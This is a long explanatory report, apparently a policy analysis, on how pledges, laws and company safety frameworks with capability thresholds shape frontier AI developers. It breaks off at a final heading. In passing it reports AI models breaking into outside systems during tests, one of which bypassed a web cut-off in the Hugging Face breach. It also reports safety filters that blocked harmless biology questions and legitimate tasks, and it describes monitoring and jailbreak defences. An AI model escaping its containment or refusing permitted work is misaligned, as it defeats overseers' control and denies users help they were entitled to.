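# Changing how frontier AI companies behave: governance measures, and capability thresholds as triggers for regulation

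## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and can write, program, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. There are few such companies, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote at the request of the state's governor, lists examples of frontier models from eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. The group has no exact boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and gives no fixed figure for computing power, because what counts as frontier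 changes over time.

Governments, courts and the companies themselves have tried to influence how developers build and release frontier AI models through governance measures: pledges, laws, lawsuits, conditions on government purchases and official powers to intervene. It is easy to show that a measure exists, but much harder to show that it made a company do something it would not have done anyway.

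### The decisions at stake

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the risk may come from a small number of choices inside these companies. Risk managers call them go/no-go decisions: whether to start a large training run, and whether to release the resulting model. A developer also chooses which dangerous abilities to test for and whether to let outsiders run their own tests. It can release a model to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, or delay it while engineers add safeguards. It can offer the model only through an online service, where staff can watch for misuse and cut off accounts, or publish the model's files for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. It also decides how much of this to make public.

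Governments want a say because a company will weigh these choices mainly by its own gains and losses, while much of the possible harm falls on strangers. The victim of a computer break-in that a model helped carry out, for example, has no contract with the model's developer. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes this trade-off (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, likewise states in its safety policy that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. Governments also know less than the companies do. The developer has seen the test results and the problems that came up in training, while officials mostly learn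 what it chooses to disclose.

### Acting before the evidence is in

When a government should act remains an open question. Bommasani and colleagues discuss what an earlier edition of the international report called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may write useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for better evidence may leave society unprepared. If AI abilities jump suddenly while it waits, it may be too late to reduce the harm at all. Bengio and colleagues restated the dilemma in 2026 and added that early rules can become entrenched even when they do not work. They also noted that the best models improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

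The California report responds partly by widening what counts as evidence. It argues that we can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode, so modelling and historical comparison can support a rule before anyone has been hurt. It also favours measures that produce evidence, such as disclosure duties, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

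A conditional rule is another way to ease the dilemma. An "if-then commitment" specifies in advance a finding and the response it requires. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, then the developer must tighten security, control access and monitor use. The developer bears little of the burden unless tests produce that finding. However, any flaw in the test weakens the rule, and the rule helps only if someone runs the test before the harm occurs. It also needs a threshold that defines when the "if" is met.

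### Three kinds of threshold

Such a line is a threshold, and AI policy uses three kinds.

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (operations on decimal numbers). The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10^26. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but compute is only an indirect measure of the model's ability, and ability is an indirect measure of danger.

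A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards or other duties apply. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the companies' own industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers rely on this kind of threshold most.

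A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Other industries have had such limits for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

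The risk threshold comes closest to what a society cares about, but it is the hardest to use because nobody can yet reliably estimate such likelihoods for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using it indirectly. Their method starts with a limit on harm. A risk model then maps the ways an ability could lead to that harm. The level of ability at which the harm would pass the limit becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests against it.

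Help with a biological weapon can serve as the example, with numbers invented for the purpose. Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most 20 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. A formula that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the yearly risk as

N × P × H,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm done by a success. With two attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the limit allows P to rise by 20 ÷ (2 × 10,000), or 0.001.

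The next step is a risk model, which divides an attack into stages, from planning to delivery. An attacker must succeed at every stage, so P is the product of the chances of success at each one. Suppose a novice without AI has a 40 percent chance of planning the attack correctly and then a 0.25 percent chance of completing the remaining stages. P is 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.001. A model that raised the chance of success at planning to 80 percent would double P to 0.002 and use up the whole allowance. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to raise novices' planning success to 80 percent, which can be tested by comparing novices who plan with the model to novices who plan without it.

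Suppose that better screening of DNA orders halves the attacker's chances in the later stages. Even perfect help with planning would then raise P by only 0.00075, which is within the limit. The danger has fallen even though the model's ability is the same. This is why Koessler and colleagues complained that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants, or too lenient if the model draws in people who would never otherwise have attempted an attack.

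Such numbers are not readily available for real cases. When Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biological weapons in July 2026, they found the evidence too thin to support a quantitative threshold and assigned no values to N or H. They did produce figures for cyberattacks, but based them on their own assumptions, which they labelled illustrative. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the frontier AI field still mostly uses capability thresholds in place of explicit limits on likelihood and severity. Anyone who sets a capability threshold this way still decides how much harm is acceptable, but does not state the amount.

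Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it found is tolerable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of the risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve, and that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

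### Whom a law covers, and what sets off a duty

Some legal thresholds only determine which companies a law covers. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, come under closer supervision whether or not they have done anything risky. Other thresholds are triggers, which bring a specific duty or official power into effect once someone establishes a particular fact. An AI law could use both. It might cover every developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and require them all to test for dangerous abilities, but require stronger protection against theft only if a test shows that the model can help a novice build a weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, with compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for further safety measures.

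The wording of a law can hide the difference. The 2023 executive order defined the models it covered partly by their performance at dangerous tasks, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons. The order used this definition to identify who had to report to the government. Although the definition reads like a capability trigger, the reporting duties did not oblige a developer to withhold or restrict a model that proved dangerous.

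Deciding which companies a law should cover is difficult. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a vague definition leads some companies to do more than the law requires and others to unintentionally do less. Bommasani and colleagues consider four bases for deciding coverage: the size of the company, the cost of the model, the model's test results and its effect on the public. They advise against ordinary measures of company size. A threshold based on headcount could leave out a small firm with an influential model, as DeepSeek showed, and include a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

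Timing also constrains triggers, because a duty cannot bind a company before the company can know the fact that triggers it. For example, a developer learns how many users a model has only after release, so that number cannot reasonably trigger a duty to handle the model's training data in a special way. Test results generally arrive after training, so a capability trigger works best between training and release and has much less influence on the decision to train.

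### How to tell whether a measure changed a decision

Four questions apply to every measure: what it requires, what triggers the requirement, who checks compliance, and what companies did that they would not have done without it.

Whether a rule works can depend on who checks if it applies. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on earlier AI rules in New York, that a rule may fail when companies alone determine whether it applies to them, because so many conclude that they don't need to do anything. A developer that designs, runs and interprets its own test is in a similar position.

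The hardest question is what a measure changed, since nobody can observe the same company without it. Comparing conduct before and after is the natural start, but it cannot separate the measure's effect from other influences. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Sixteen developers had promised such documents at a summit in Seoul the year before, and lawmakers in California and the European Union were turning parts of the practice into law, so the count cannot show how much the promise or the lawmaking contributed. Companies also prepare for a law before it takes effect, so a comparison that starts on the effective date may miss most of the change.

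Comparing companies that a measure covers with companies that it does not can help show the measure's effect. Anterola and colleagues give an example from April 2026. OpenAI's policy contained a capability threshold for cyberattacks. When its model GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, OpenAI classified it as past the threshold, added safeguards, opened a restricted-access programme and published the results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no protocol. Anterola and colleagues attribute the contrast to the threshold. That is convincing as an explanation of the companies' procedures, but it is weaker as evidence about safety, because a company can restrict a model without a threshold that requires it, and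 these two companies differed in many other ways. Assessing safety would require comparing who could use each model and under what safeguards.

It also helps to ask what a developer gives up by acting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the economic point that audits and certification are informative because they are "costly to fake". A developer gives something up when it delays a release, refuses a customer or leaves an outside tester free to publish bad news. It gives up almost nothing by issuing a statement of principles, so it might issue one whatever it intended to do.

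A company may do something costly for reasons other than a governance measure. A developer might limit access because it is short of computing capacity, because large customers want assurances, or because its lawyers fear a lawsuit in another country. The evidence that a measure caused an act is strongest when the act was expensive, came soon after the measure, was absent among similar companies the measure didn't cover, and has no obvious commercial motive. Few cases will meet all four conditions. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws had affected companies' practices, and found little evidence on how far companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. Such comparisons can also miss a real effect, because a company's quiet decision not to train or release a model leaves almost no public trace.

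## Pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

Promises are the quickest governance measure to obtain because no legislature has to vote on them. Between July 2023 and November 2026, leading AI developers made four sets of public promises to governments: two to the White House, one at a summit in Seoul and one in Paris. None carried a penalty, though a company that broke a promise risked embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

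### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration had sought. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

Two of the commitments concerned product safety. Companies would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. Two more concerned security. Companies would protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In the other four, companies promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, publish what each model could and could not do, study harms to society, and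 apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

Between the first two rounds of commitments, the White House changed which models they covered, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In July they covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company whose next model fell short of GPT-4 had no obligations for it. From September they covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which brought in companies behind the frontier. But "more powerful" was not defined, and each company judged for itself whether a new model qualified.

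The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody was responsible for monitoring whether they did. The government never revoked the commitments, even after it rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues tried to provide the missing check on whether companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers disregarded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They scored 16 companies, making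 480 judgements in total.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent (four indicators). On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned every available point, so most of the promises were possible to keep and document.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned eight of a possible 48 points between them. The zeros are hard to interpret. A company with a zero could have protected its weights badly, or protected them well and kept the details from potential thieves. It could also have had little to protect, since some signatories mostly do not develop their own models.

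A zero for public reporting is much more informative than a zero for any of the other seven commitments. Only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company that published no report broke its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept the other commitments without telling the public.

Earlier signatories tended to score higher than later ones. The six best performers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all signed in the first round, and each scored at least 60 percent. The overall average was 53 percent, so the other ten must have averaged below 50 percent. However, the six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the July commitments had been written around the kind of model they sold. Apple, the last to sign, had only five months before the scoring closed. The gap probably reflects the kind of company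 that signed first more than any effect of signing early.

The scores can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so there are no non-signatories or earlier scores to compare them with. They also counted evidence from as early as the beginning of 2023, six months before the first company signed. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's dangers, including tests by outside experts. Such work could earn points under the rubric even though the pledge can't have caused it. To isolate the pledge's effect, someone would have to apply the same 30 indicators to the companies as they stood in June 2023 and to developers that never signed.

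Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges fit the signatory's business, name a specific goal, and state what evidence would show the company had met it. They also suggest that six months after signing, each company publish a report on what it did for each commitment, partly so that readers can tell whether its conduct changed.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, came closer to this standard because signatories agreed to produce a particular document by a particular date. Sixteen companies signed at the start: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included firms from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China, so no single country's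 law could easily have covered them all.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. A company could define these by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or by other factors, as long as it was possible to tell when a model had crossed one. The framework also had to explain what the company would do if that happened. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or release the model.

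This if-then rule was demanding as written. But the company chose the threshold, ran the test and judged the result, and outsiders could easily check only whether the document existed.

Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledge had published a safety framework by the end of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit began, so the pledge cannot explain why those three exist. Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in February 2025, the month of the deadline, though xAI released only a draft and issued the final version in August. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline, and they faced no sanction.

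The best evidence that any of these pledges made companies do something is that six companies published in the month of the deadline. It is hard to think of a commercial reason for all of them to finish such a document within the same few weeks. Comparing them with companies outside the pledge is less helpful, because DeepSeek, which had not signed, had published no framework by then, but neither had Zhipu, a Chinese developer that had signed. Publishing a document also requires little of a company. The Seoul promise to abandon a model that no safeguard could make acceptable would require a great deal, but it is also the promise outsiders are least able to check.

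The companies only partly kept their promise to set thresholds. Most of the published frameworks name dangerous abilities and link them to stronger safeguards, which meets the wording of the commitment. But many describe the abilities only in words, without specifying a test result, which leaves the company considerable room to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Several companies have since loosened their frameworks, which the Seoul commitments did not prevent.

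### The White House accord of September 2026

The next large American pledge followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed pledges in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign.

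The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. It provides for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- Internal controls track a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
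- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

The third layer provides some of the verification that the 2023 commitments lacked. But the accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. The public will learn the report's contents only if the company or the auditor releases them. The power of the board committee will also vary between companies. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a committee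 there would be in a weak position if it wanted to delay a model against his wishes.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false claims by companies.

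Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices they promised, and that existing controls sometimes failed: the OpenAI model behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web. OpenAI had also had a board committee on safety since 2024. Evidence that the accord had an effect would therefore have to come from companies that lacked one of the four layers in September 2026 and then added it.

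On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI had the highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues, but their evidence ended in 2024, so the newspaper's report doesn't contradict the score. The report does suggest that a company can have good published procedures and still override them when it is in a hurry.

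### Paris, November 2026

Six weeks later President Macron of France obtained a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

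Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and when only their own staff are using it. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

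### Whether pledges are worth having

Supporters can argue that pledges are faster than laws. The White House had its first seven signatures in July 2023, a year before the European Union's AI Act became law. Pledges can also include companies from different countries, as the Seoul list does. Wang and colleagues add that pledges let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. When one approach works, lawmakers can copy it. Three of the Seoul signatories had safety frameworks in May 2024, and by 2026 California required large developers to publish one. The Seoul pledge helped make such frameworks normal in between, although legislators could have copied the idea directly from those three companies.

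The first objection to these pledges is that they carry no penalty, so a company can sign one and then do little or nothing. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Vague wording makes this easier, because nobody can prove a breach of a duty to support evaluation "where appropriate". Secrecy can also make it easier. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that the White House and leading AI companies agreed on another voluntary framework in August 2026, and that the government kept the rules private.

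A company can also withdraw from a pledge with few consequences, and competition gives it a motive to do so. Pledges are therefore likely to work best for steps that demand little of a company, such as publishing a framework, and worst for the delays and refusals that would reduce risk most. The record since 2023 fits this pattern but is too limited to prove it.

Critics also fear that a pledge will take the place of a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued after the September accord that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm. A voluntary accord that relieves the pressure to act is a loss if the government would otherwise have passed a binding rule, but if it would have done nothing, even a weak promise gives the public and future legislators something to hold the companies to. Washington was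 closer to the second case in September 2026, as Trump opposed new federal rules and Congress was deadlocked. The accord acknowledges that its measures may eventually become law. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

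## Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The Seoul pledge obliged companies to publish a safety framework but let each one decide how strict to make it. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time. Anthropic had already published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

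### From a danger to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual steps. It starts by naming the dangers the company will track. Each must have a plausible route to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The AI ability behind the danger must be measurable. The harm must be irreversible or too sudden to stop, and it must not have been possible with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

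OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds for each danger. A model is "High" if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm and "Critical" if it opens a new one. In biology, a High model helps novices create known threats, while a Critical model either helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carries out the whole engineering process without human help.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and decides in advance what score would mean a model may have reached a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials.

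At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group weighs a model's scores with other evidence and recommends whether to treat the model as past the threshold. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The last step is to apply safeguards. Before release, a High model needs enough protection against misuse, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, or limiting access to trusted customers. It also needs security against theft. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, because a thief could steal it before release and the model itself could do damage during a test.

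### How the three leading policies differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but they word it differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, sets the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help they could not have got from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 refers to helping actors with low to medium resources cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure. Each company decides for itself what counts as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe".

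The companies are more exact about AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a sustained fivefold acceleration, so that a generation of improvement that took months in 2024 takes about four weeks. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly results from automation. A sustained threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's if both were measured from the same baseline. Each company also has an alternative test based on what the models can do. Anthropic's test is whether the models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

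They also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI ties each threshold to safeguards the company must have in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it will take on its own from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added another set of levels in some domains, according to an update to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the change an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

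### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The first serious test of Anthropic's policy came on 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier models had needed only ASL-2, but the policy required the much stricter ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

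Since October 2024 the rule had required Anthropic's staff to make an affirmative case that a new model was still well short of the threshold. If they could not, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

In one trial, Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Plans averaged 25 percent in the internet-only group and 63 percent in the group with Claude, about two and a half times as high. Anthropic considered this increase too close to the level of concern to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had. It described the step up to ASL-3 as precautionary and provisional.

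More testing would not have settled the question quickly. In explaining a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, the company has a more powerful model.

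The main change for users was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read what a user types and what Claude writes and block dangerous material about weapons. Plans published in October 2024 described three further layers of protection (Anthropic, 2026). Access controls would let vetted researchers work under looser filters. Slower monitoring would re-examine conversations afterwards, using a model that needs less computing power to pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would also look for new "jailbreaks", or ways around the filters, and retrain the classifiers to block them.

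The security measures protected the model's weights. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls at launch, including a rule that no employee could reach the weights without a second person's approval. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing something as large as the weights would take longer and be easier to notice.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously the exclusion had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. That is a fair argument about biological weapons, but the company made the change just before it had to meet the standard, and an outsider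 cannot tell whether the analysis or the deadline prompted it.

Anthropic later wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", but it did not give a total. An earlier prototype of the classifiers had increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7 percent, a substantial expense for a company that sells access to its models. The ASL-3 filters also blocked some users' harmless questions about biology.

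This is fairly good evidence that a company's own threshold can change its conduct. The safeguards were costly, Anthropic introduced them with the first model it could not confirm was below the threshold, and the company says it developed the classifiers to comply with the policy. But that account comes from the people who wrote the policy, and Anthropic might have built some filters anyway to protect its reputation.

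### OpenAI's High and Critical models

OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as its first High model in biology. ChatGPT agent is a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. Like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

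OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to a model that reached the Critical threshold. Its 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same year, identified the missing response as an important gap.

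On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Further tests gave stronger evidence of these abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient and announced that it would release the model soon. It released Astra two days later.

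The safeguards made Astra less convenient and more expensive to run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could block legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. About one in twelve got past the model's own refusals, which is why OpenAI also used separate filters and monitoring.

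OpenAI also delayed some training, but the threshold was only part of the reason. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The two-week pause followed a different OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, which would probably have led to tighter security under any framework. The extra monitoring of Astra is easier to attribute to the threshold, because OpenAI introduced it when it decided that the model might be Critical. According to the company, the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored.

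Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is debatable. It continued some training and testing of Astra after 7 August, under stricter controls. In its defence, it had not yet concluded that the model was Critical, and by the time it did, it had described the safeguards it considered sufficient. But OpenAI itself decided when its duty to halt began and when it had met that duty. The updated framework was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the document, eleven days after announcing that it might already have a Critical model.

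These decisions depend heavily on the staff who make them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July, just before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

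Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It now commits to delaying development in only two situations, both of which involve models that could largely automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is arguably the most likely situation and the one in which a promise to pause would matter most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

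The earlier promise was weaker than it looked, because in principle it had always depended on other companies. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. In the second version, the company widened this exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before the rewrite, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not follow. It now commits to weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

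Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic adds that one company may be unable to provide some of the protection it had envisioned for later models. A RAND Corporation study found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

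Another argument for the change is that it should make Anthropic's assessments more candid. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to stop work, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. To encourage candor, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress.

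Critics doubt that reports can replace a promise. A company that releases a model after publicly promising not to would face a scandal, but one that first publishes a report admitting high risk will probably attract much less attention. Williams and Freund also note that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe its promise was binding. They argue that if only joint action can work, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could also take on some unconditional duties that are easy to meet, such as requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability.

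On balance, Williams and Freund came to support the rewrite. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred that it change the policy openly rather than break its promise or use the exception to escape it. Their reasoning is only a partial defence of the new policy, because it also implies that the old threshold would not have stopped the company when stopping became expensive.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

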